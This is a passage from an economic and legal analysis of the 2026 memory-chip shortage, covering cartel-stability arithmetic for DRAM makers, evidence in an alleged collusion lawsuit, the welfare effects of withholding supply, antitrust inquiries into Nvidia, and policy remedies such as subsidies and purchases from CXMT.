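Cheating brings in an extra 178 once. If the agreement then collapses for good, the cheat loses 133 in every later period. Whether that is worth it depends on the discount factor δ, the value today of one dollar of profit in the next period. Keeping the agreement pays if

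133 × δ / (1 − δ) ≥ 178

which means that δ has to be at least 16/28, or about 0.57. With n equal companies and this kind of demand, the minimum is (n + 1)² / ((n + 1)² + 4n). It rises to 0.75 for ten companies, so large groups find it harder to cooperate.

Three memory makers would pass this test easily. If investors want a return of 10% a year, a dollar of profit next year is worth 91 cents today. The agreement would hold even if two makers took five years to notice the third cheating and respond, because δ would still be 0.62. If everyone expected the boom to end and profits to halve after the current period, the minimum δ would rise to 0.73, which the makers would still meet if they could respond within about three years.

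The test doesn't help the plaintiffs much because it is so easy to pass. Each company might hold back because it expects the others to retaliate if it doesn't, even if they have never discussed it. Economists call this tacit collusion, and it raises prices just as an explicit agreement would, but courts generally treat it as lawful parallelism. Members of explicit cartels usually talk because they have to settle on a price and on each member's share, which is hard to do just by watching each other.

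### What the companies would need to agree on

When every factory is full, no company can cheat on an agreement by selling more. In the example, the price at a capacity of 30 is 70 with or without an agreement. An agreement to limit total output would have been useful to the makers in the glut of 2022 and 2023, when they had idle lines. Since the autumn of 2025 it would have achieved almost nothing, and only an agreement to limit new capacity would have been useful.

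Suppose each of the three companies has 10 units of capacity, and new capacity costs 30 per unit over its life. These are their profits after paying for any new capacity:

| | Total capacity | Price | Profit of each company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody builds | 30 | 70 | 500 |
| One company builds 5 units | 35 | 65 | 525 for the builder, 450 for the others |
| Each decides for itself | 37.5 | 62.5 | 456 |

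An agreement not to build would raise each company's profit from 456 to 500. A company that built alone would earn 525, but only until the others built too. Memory factories take more than three years to build, and rivals can see the construction sites and machine orders. They could start their own factories long before the cheating company sold a chip from its new one. An agreement about capacity would therefore be easier to police than one about output, because a company can hide extra shipments.

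All three companies are spending more on factories, which suggests they haven't agreed not to build. They could have agreed to build more slowly, but that would leave sales to CXMT, which isn't accused of taking part and has already taken some of their market share. In 2016, they could hold back without losing sales to CXMT.

The companies could also agree on how to divide full factories between HBM and ordinary DRAM, which is closer to what the complaint alleges. A company could cheat on that agreement by moving wafers back to ordinary DRAM, and it would have a reason to, because DDR5 now brings in more money per wafer than HBM4. If no maker moved any wafers back once its contracts allowed it to, that would support the plaintiffs' case more than the original shift to HBM did. Even without an agreement, though, each maker might hold back to keep ordinary DRAM expensive.

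### Evidence that would settle the case

The companies' answers to the complaint are due on December 7, and the first conference to plan the case is on January 12, 2027. If the case continues, the plaintiffs will be able to demand internal records. To reach trial, they will need evidence that tends to rule out independent action, which is a higher bar than plausible allegations.

The allegation about the customer questions should be among the easiest to check, because customers already have copies of the questions. If the wording matches, the companies' files should show who wrote it and when. A draft that one company received from another would nearly prove coordination. If each company's sales staff wrote its own questions after complaints about double ordering, the plaintiffs would lose their strongest allegation.

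Board papers about factories would show what prices each company expected and what it thought its rivals would do. A forecast based on rivals' public spending plans would be ordinary, but a precise figure for a rival's unannounced plans would need an explanation. The most useful messages, phone records and calendars would be those from the months around the key decisions in late 2022, spring 2025 and January 2026.

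Monthly records of how many wafers each company started, and for which product, would test the claim about supply directly. If a company left lines idle after the autumn of 2025 while turning away profitable orders, that would be strong evidence of withholding supply, though the company could have acted alone. Records of one company trying to win customers from the other two would count against a conspiracy.

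A member of a cartel could also confess. The Justice Department still does not prosecute the first company to report a criminal price-fixing agreement, and that company can limit what it pays in private lawsuits if it helps the plaintiffs. Triple damages could be very large at today's prices, so a guilty company would have a strong reason to come forward first. No company has publicly done so, but this is only mild evidence that they did not collude, because applications can stay secret for a long time.

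## The arguments for and against limiting supply, and what governments can do

A company can keep its product scarce without any agreement with its rivals. How much harm this does, if any, depends on whether the factories are full.

### What withholding destroys

In the earlier example, buyers will take Q units at a price of 100 − Q, each unit costs 20 to make, and the factories can make 60. A monopolist sells only 40:

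| | All 60 sold | 20 withheld | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 40 | 60 | +20 |
| Buyers' gain | 1,800 | 800 | −1,000 |
| Seller's profit | 1,200 | 1,600 | +400 |
| Total | 3,000 | 2,400 | −600 |

The buyers' gain is the most they would have paid minus what they did pay. The 20 withheld units would have been worth an average of 50 to the people who went without, and would have cost 20 each to make, so withholding them destroys 600 of value. The 40 remaining buyers pay 20 more per unit, which moves 800 from them to the seller. The seller ends up only 400 ahead because it also gives up a profit of 20 on each of the 20 units it withholds.

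If the 20 units were finished chips that sat in a warehouse until they were obsolete, the loss would be 1,000, because the cost of making them would also be wasted.

Building too little does similar damage. When capacity was 30 and each new unit of it cost 30, competing firms expanded to 50 and a monopolist didn't expand. The 20 units the monopolist didn't add would have been worth an average of 60 each and cost 50 each, including the 30 for capacity, so the loss is 200. With three equal rivals, capacity stopped at 37.5 and the loss is about 78.

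When all 30 units sell at 70 and nobody can make more, the high price transfers 1,500 from buyers to sellers without reducing their combined gain.

### Sharing out scarce chips by price

The case for high prices is strongest when factories are full. The 30 people who buy at 70 value a unit at 85 on average. If a law held the price at 20, eighty people would want a unit, and a lottery among them would pick people who value it at 60 on average. The total gain, after costs, would fall from 1,950 to 1,200. Rationing a real shortage badly can therefore lose more value than a monopolist does by withholding supply.

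Buyers as a group would still prefer the lottery, because they would gain 1,200 instead of 450. But the seller would earn nothing towards a new factory, and the winners could resell their units at 70 and collect the scarcity rent themselves, as gamers do when they buy an RTX 5090 at list price and resell it on eBay for more.

None of this defends withholding. A monopolist with 20 unsold units isn't sending them to the people who value them most, or to anybody.

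Willingness to pay is also a poor measure of need when some buyers are much richer than others. Suppose a household with an income of $20,000 a year would pay at most $300 for its only laptop, and a household with $200,000 would pay $600 for a spare one. If only one laptop is available, the richer household gets it. Economists often assume that an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone with twice the income. On that assumption, the laptop would do about five times as much good in the poorer household, because $300 is 1.5% of its income and $600 is 0.3% of the richer household's.

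The table has the same problem. It adds up gains and losses as if a dollar were worth the same to everyone, so the 800 that moves from buyers to the seller cancels out. It shouldn't cancel out if the buyers are poorer than the seller's shareholders.

The usual reply is that governments should give poor people money and leave prices alone, since a family given $300 might prefer to spend it on something else. That is a good argument where governments do give money, but no government has compensated the people who can no longer find a $90 phone, so for them the alternative to a cheaper phone is no help.

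Companies' bids can also be a poor measure of what chips are worth to society. An AI company may pay a high price for chips partly to take customers from a rival, which is worth a lot to the company and much less to everyone else. But AI tools may benefit many people who pay little for them, in which case the bids are too low, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

Memory suppliers clearly serve cloud companies first. Alex He writes in *From AI Data Centres to Your Next Smartphone* that favoring them is rational, because they order huge volumes and care far less about price than consumer electronics makers do. CSIS expects that universities and even governments will also struggle to pay, and that the gap in access to computing between the largest technology companies and everyone else will widen.

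### Paying for research and factories

Nvidia spent years developing software for AI before many people wanted it, and a company takes that kind of risk only if success would be very profitable. Profits from successful products also have to cover the cost of failed ones. This is the reasoning behind patents, which let an inventor charge a monopoly price for a limited time.

Withholding supply is an expensive way to raise the money, though. In the table, buyers lose 1,000 and the seller gains 400, so each dollar of extra profit costs buyers $2.50. A research grant paid from taxes would almost certainly cost the public less per dollar, even allowing for officials who back the wrong projects.

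Also, Nvidia's operating profit in the latest quarter was more than eight times its operating expenses, which include all of its research spending. Scarcity rent from full factories would give Google, Amazon and AMD as much reason to develop rival chips as today's profits do.

### Guarding against gluts

Memory makers have a better argument for limiting supply, because gluts have bankrupted some of them. Germany's Qimonda became insolvent in 2009 and Japan's Elpida in 2012. Micron bought Elpida, which is partly why buyers now depend on three companies. If cutting output in a slump keeps a maker in business, customers may be better off in the next boom.

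Chipmakers are justified in cutting output when a chip sells for less than the cost they would avoid by not making it, because producing it wastes silicon and electricity. The dispute is over whether they should also cut output when buyers would still pay more than that cost, and whether they need the extra income to survive.

The example suggests that they usually don't. Suppose demand alternates between slumps, when the 60 units sell for 40 each, and booms, when they sell for 100. Each unit earns 20 above its running cost in a slump and 80 in a boom. If capacity costs 30 per unit, producers can recover that cost without withholding any units as long as at least one year in six is a boom.

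A chipmaker still has to get through the slump, and investors who have just lost money may refuse to lend to it. That justifies saving some of the boom's profits, but not restricting output during the boom as well.

### Protecting the value of chips already sold

Some neoclouds, which rent out AI chips, borrow money using those chips as collateral. CoreWeave, one of the largest, borrowed $2.3 billion this way in 2023 against its Nvidia chips. If Nvidia suddenly sold far more chips, the collateral would lose value.

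Suppose customers have bought 40 chips at 60 each and borrowed 45 against each one. The seller then releases 20 more chips and the price drops to 40. Every loan is now larger than the value of the chip securing it. Lenders might demand repayment, and borrowers who had to sell their chips would push the price down further. A seller known for keeping prices steady would spare its customers this risk, so they could borrow more cheaply.

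But the older chips still do the same work after the price falls. Their owners lose 800 on paper, anyone who buys a used chip pays that much less, and the 20 extra units create 600 of new value. Bankruptcies have real costs, such as machines standing idle while creditors argue. Lenders can limit these costs by lending 30 against each chip instead of 45. They have to allow for falling values anyway, because Nvidia keeps releasing better chips.

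Nvidia's financing of its customers also creates a risk for memory makers, which plan factories partly around Nvidia's orders. If those customers failed at the same time, the new factories would open during a glut, even if Nvidia could easily absorb its own losses.

Scarcity can also protect a large seller from competition if startups that design rival chips can't get memory or factory space. Advance orders harm these startups least when the orders fund new capacity.

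### What the law says about one company's prices

In the United States, the monopolist in the table probably hasn't broken the law. Section 2 of the Sherman Act forbids a company to win or keep a monopoly by shutting out rivals, but it allows a company to have a monopoly and charge monopoly prices. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), a case about a phone company that gave competitors poor access to its network, the Supreme Court called charging monopoly prices "an important element of the free-market system", because the chance to do so encourages companies to take risks. The Court also held that a monopolist rarely has a duty to help its rivals.

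Nvidia would face more legal risk if it threatened to cut off customers who bought AMD's chips, or offered discounts only to loyal customers, because such terms can keep rivals out. Buying up scarce parts is harder to challenge in court. In *Weyerhaeuser v. Ross-Simmons* (2007), a sawmill accused a larger competitor of bidding up the price of logs to drive it out of business. The Supreme Court required proof that the bidding had pushed the larger company into selling its own product at a loss, with a good chance of recovering the money later. Nvidia sells its chips far above cost, so a rival that accused it of cornering memory could hardly pass that test.

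European law goes further, because Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids a dominant company to impose "unfair" prices. Under *United Brands*, a 1978 judgment on banana prices, a court asks whether the gap between cost and price is excessive and, if so, whether the price is unfair in itself or compared with competing products.

Nvidia's 75% margin might well fail the first question, but so would the price of 70 in the example with 30 units, which comes from competing firms with full factories. A regulator that ignored the shortage would penalize a seller for high demand, and ordering a price cut would leave buyers queuing for the limited supply. This is partly why European authorities have mostly used the power against sellers of old medicines, where factory capacity isn't short and the research was paid for long ago. In 2021, for example, the drug company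 Aspen settled a case by agreeing to cut the prices of six cancer medicines by 73% on average.

Article 102 also lists "limiting production" to the harm of consumers as an abuse, which fits withholding supply better than the pricing rule does. But it applies only to dominant companies. The European Commission considers dominance unlikely below a market share of 40%, and Samsung, the largest DRAM maker, has about 38%. Dominance would be much easier to show for Nvidia.

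Chinese law also forbids unfairly high prices. In 2015, China fined the American chip designer Qualcomm about $975 million in a case over patent fees.

### The inquiries into Nvidia

The US Justice Department has been investigating Nvidia since 2024. In August of that year, *Nvidia braces for antitrust probes* (Mendoza, 2024) reported that the department was reviewing the company's sales practices and recent acquisitions. A month later, *Nvidia slapped with subpoena as legal challenges mount* (King and Nylen, 2024) reported that the department had moved from questionnaires to legally binding demands for information, sent to Nvidia and other companies. Nvidia denied receiving a subpoena.

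Officials were concerned that Nvidia made it hard to switch suppliers and penalized customers who also bought other companies' chips, according to the Taipei Times (2024). In a shortage, a seller can penalize a customer by delivering late, and the customer would struggle to prove that the delay was a penalty. Officials could check for this by comparing delivery records with customers' purchases from AMD.

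The department has since added questions about two deals. In September 2026, Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026) relayed a New York Times report that the department was investigating whether Nvidia had structured a licensing agreement with Groq, a startup that designs AI chips, to avoid antitrust scrutiny. Companies normally have to notify the government before a large acquisition, but they may not have to before a licensing deal.

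The other deal is Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, for almost $13 billion. Tom's Hardware's *Dept of Justice reportedly probes Nvidia* explains that the platform is an important distribution point, which Nvidia could use to favor its own products. Hess (2026), in *Nvidia under probe by US justice officials over Hugging Face acquisition*, reports that this review is running alongside the older investigation. The government may find the merger easier to challenge, because it has to prove only that the merger may substantially reduce competition, not past misconduct.

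On November 12, the day Nvidia announced Huang's resignation, the news site Semafor reported that several Justice Department investigations could involve the company. Nieuws.nl's *Nvidia dreigt met onderzoeken van Amerikaanse justitie* (2026) summarizes the report, which relied on two government officials. One investigation is the antitrust inquiry, and two others concern other technology companies. There was no sign of criminal charges in any of them.

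Some inquiries into Nvidia concern matters other than competition. In December, sources told ABC News that the Justice Department had subpoenaed the company over the possible smuggling of advanced chips (*Nvidia subpoenaed by Justice Department in alleged AI chip smuggling probe*, 2026). Senior Democrats in Congress are investigating the Trump administration's dealings with Nvidia, according to Law360's *Top Dems Launch Probe Into Trump Admin's Nvidia Dealings*. Neither inquiry would give gamers or laptop buyers information about prices.

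French competition officials searched Nvidia's local offices in 2023, according to press reports. The French authority's 2024 study of generative AI listed limits on production among the risks posed by chip suppliers. The authority was also concerned about the industry's dependence on Nvidia's software and about Nvidia's investments in cloud companies such as CoreWeave. Nvidia has told investors that regulators in the EU, Britain and China have asked how it allocates supply. Those inquiries are more directly related to scarcity than anything known about the American cases.

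China's market regulator opened its own investigation of Nvidia in December 2024. In September 2025 it announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had violated the conditions China set in 2020 when it approved Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox, a networking company. Those conditions included continuing to supply Chinese customers on fair terms. American export rules have since barred Nvidia from selling its best chips in China, so the case involves trade policy as much as market power.

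### What different remedies would do

The table gives rough effects on the price of ordinary memory, using the elasticity of 0.3 from earlier sections.

| Remedy | Effect on the price of ordinary memory | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| Make Nvidia sell 10% more AI chips | About 7% higher | After a long court case |
| Subsidize new factories | Lower, depending on how many open | About 2030 |
| Move 5% of world output to consumer products | About 32% lower for consumer products, 34% higher for data centers | Months |
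| Let American companies buy from CXMT | Almost none | Months |
| Let CXMT double its output | 18–25% lower | Years |

Antitrust is the slowest option for governments. The Justice Department sued Google over its search business in 2020, won in 2024 and got a ruling on remedies in 2025. Building a memory factory takes less time. A successful case against Nvidia could also raise laptop prices, because more AI chips would be made and each one needs memory. That is no reason to drop the case, since AI customers would gain, but it is unlikely to make RAM cheaper.

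A ruling against the memory makers would lower prices only if they had agreed to limit supply. In the earlier example, ending an agreement not to build new factories cut the price from 70 to 62.5, but only after the factories opened.

#### Subsidies

Subsidies deal directly with the lack of factories. The 2022 CHIPS Act set aside $39 billion for manufacturing, of which Micron received more than $6 billion. CSIS says Micron makes less than 2% of its memory in the United States.

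In July 2026 Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House of Representatives' China committee, accused the Trump administration of helping to cause the price surge by delaying subsidies to Samsung and SK Hynix. His letter, published by the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026), cites $4.74 billion for Samsung and $458 million for SK Hynix. The delays can't explain much of the surge because, according to the letter, Samsung's money was for logic chips, which process data, and SK Hynix's was for an HBM plant. Khanna's argument is stronger when applied to the future, because a company that doubts it will get a promised grant has one more reason to delay building.

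American companies can also claim a tax credit, now 35%, on the cost of a chip factory if they start building by the end of 2026. SEMI, the chip industry's trade association, wants Congress to extend it. The earlier example of waiting shows what an extension might do. There, a factory cost 100 and would be worth 180 if the boom lasted and 40 if it didn't:

| | Gain from building now | Gain from waiting a year |
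|---|---|---|
| No credit | 10 | 36 |
| 35% credit that is about to expire | 45 | 36 |
| 35% credit that continues | 45 | 52 |

The expiring credit makes building a factory now better than waiting, while a permanent credit would make both more attractive and leave waiting the better choice. Extending the credit would probably bring more factories in the long run, but it would remove a reason to start one this month. Congress could encourage both early and long-term building by extending the credit at a rate that falls each year.

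Either way, taxpayers would be paying companies with very high margins. The argument for doing so is that a large maker ignores how much buyers gain when its new factory lowers prices, so it builds less than would be best overall.

#### Reserving memory for consumer products

On June 3, nine associations representing cable and telecoms companies, carmakers, retailers and makers of medical devices wrote to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. NCTA's *Industry Coalition Letter re Memory Shortage* (2026) asks for faster expansion in the United States and allied countries, use of trade deals and CHIPS Act programs, and fewer regulatory barriers. It also asks the government to ensure that memory capacity serves "all segments of the market". CSIS reports that Senator Bernie Moreno pressed Lutnick along similar lines, especially on behalf of the car industry.

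The letter doesn't say how the government would ensure it. The fastest and most direct way would be to make memory companies set aside output for consumer products. If data centers take 60 of every 100 units of memory, the middle of CSIS's range, everyone else gets 40. With a demand elasticity of 0.3, moving 5 units from data centers to the other buyers would cut the price those buyers pay by about a third, since (40/45)^(1/0.3) ≈ 0.68.

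If a government reserved memory for consumer electronics makers at a lower price, data centers would pay about twice as much as laptop makers for much the same chips. A laptop maker could earn more by reselling its memory than by building laptops. To stop resale, the government would have to track chips around the world, and most of them come from South Korean companies. Long-term agreements are another obstacle, because customers have already paid deposits for a large part of the output. A phone maker could also put its reserved memory into $1,200 phones, so the scheme wouldn't necessarily help the people whom high prices hurt most.

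SEMI's *Demand-Driven Memory Chip Shortage and Recommended Federal Actions* (2026), a letter dated July 1, gives the chip industry's response to such ideas. It warns against interventions that distort decisions on prices or capacity, which it believes would risk "prolonging the demand downturn", although the letter is about a shortage caused by high demand. SEMI maintains that memory makers are running their factories at full capacity and expanding as fast as they can. It projects that they will spend $52 billion on equipment for their most modern type of factory in 2026, 29% more than in 2025, and $57 billion in 2027.

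Those are large sums, but the first is about a quarter of the revenue from DRAM alone in the third quarter of 2026. An 11% increase in 2027 also looks small when prices have risen severalfold. Makers may lack finished buildings for the machines, and they have since raised their spending plans, so the figures don't show that any of them is deliberately delaying. But the figures do make the claim of "as quickly as possible" hard to accept without seeing the plans.

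SEMI would rather have the government help buyers, for instance with tax credits on electronics. In the example with 30 units, giving every buyer 10 raises the price from 70 to 80. The buyers are no better off, and the sellers collect an extra 300. A credit in one country would work better, because its shoppers buy only a small part of the world's memory and would barely raise the price. If many governments offered credits, most of the money would end up with Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron.

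Both letters ask regulators to approve redesigned products faster, which would cost little and would let a maker of medical devices that depends on scarce DDR4 switch to a newer type of memory.

#### Chinese memory

In June, Apple sought the US government's approval to buy memory from CXMT, according to *Apple wants US approval to buy chips from CXMT* (Constantin, 2026). By July, it was reportedly testing devices with CXMT's chips (Moon, 2026, *Apple reportedly testing RAM chips from US-blocked Chinese company*).

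Apple doesn't strictly need permission. Stanciuc (2026), in *Why the US cannot stop Apple buying Chinese memory chips*, sets out the rules:

| Restriction | Applies to | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon list of Chinese military companies | CXMT and YMTC | Signals concern, doesn't ban commercial purchases |
| Commerce Department's Entity List | YMTC only | Requires a license to send the company American goods or technology |
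| Rule on sharing product information | CXMT and YMTC | Requires a license before an American company can share designs for a customized chip |

American companies can therefore buy standard chips from both CXMT and YMTC. Apple's chief operating officer, Sabih Khan, has said that "there isn't a lot of customization" in the memory it uses. Apple wanted the Commerce Department to assure it that CXMT wouldn't join YMTC on the Entity List. Lutnick answered in August that the administration was "not in favor" of the purchases and had told Apple so plainly. A company that depends on the government for tariff relief may treat that as a ban. Starting in December 2027, a law passed in 2022 will also limit federal agencies' purchases of electronics that contain either company's chips.

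Lawmakers of both parties want tighter rules. The House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Whitesides to Secretary Lutnick* (2026) argues that buying from CXMT and YMTC would subsidize the Chinese military, and that China floods markets with subsidized goods to destroy its competitors' profits. John Moolenaar, a Republican, and George Whitesides, a Democrat, ask Lutnick to consider adding CXMT to the Entity List and to prohibit Chinese memory in AI systems, data centers, federal computers and critical infrastructure. The letter opposes Apple's plan, but its proposed prohibition doesn't mention phones or laptops.

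The fear of subsidized Chinese competition is hard to justify in 2026, when Micron's gross margin is 87%. It could be justified in 2029 or 2030, when new factories open around the world and Chinese companies have less reason than their rivals to cut production in a glut. A government could allow purchases of Chinese memory for a fixed number of years, to increase supply now without threatening Micron's survival later.

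According to CSIS, the established memory makers also oppose letting Chinese suppliers in. They have an obvious interest in saying so.

Both sides probably exaggerate how much the purchases would affect prices. CXMT can't quickly make more chips either. If Apple bought some of its output, CXMT's present customers, many of them Chinese phone makers, would have to buy more from Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron. Apple would gain another supplier and more bargaining power, but the world would have the same amount of memory. CSIS describes a compromise in which American companies would use Chinese chips only in products they sell in China. This would ease the security concern by keeping Chinese chips out of phones sold in the United States, but it wouldn't increase the supply of memory.

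American export controls on chipmaking machines matter more for prices. They limit the equipment CXMT can buy, and relaxing them could let it grow much faster. But CXMT could use the same machines to make HBM for Chinese AI chips, which is what the US government most wants to prevent. Moolenaar and Whitesides want to tighten the controls so that Chinese memory makers "never catch up".

CXMT is challenging its place on the Pentagon's list in court, according to *Potential Apple RAM supplier CXMT sues feds* (AppleInsider, 2026). In November, Senator Tom Cotton called for shutting the company out of the American market altogether (Seyfferth, 2026, *Senator Cotton fordert US-Verbot für Chinas Speicherhersteller CXMT*). Putting CXMT on the Entity List wouldn't do that, because the list restricts what Americans may sell to a company, and they could still buy its standard chips. Shutting it out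 would require a new rule against buying them.
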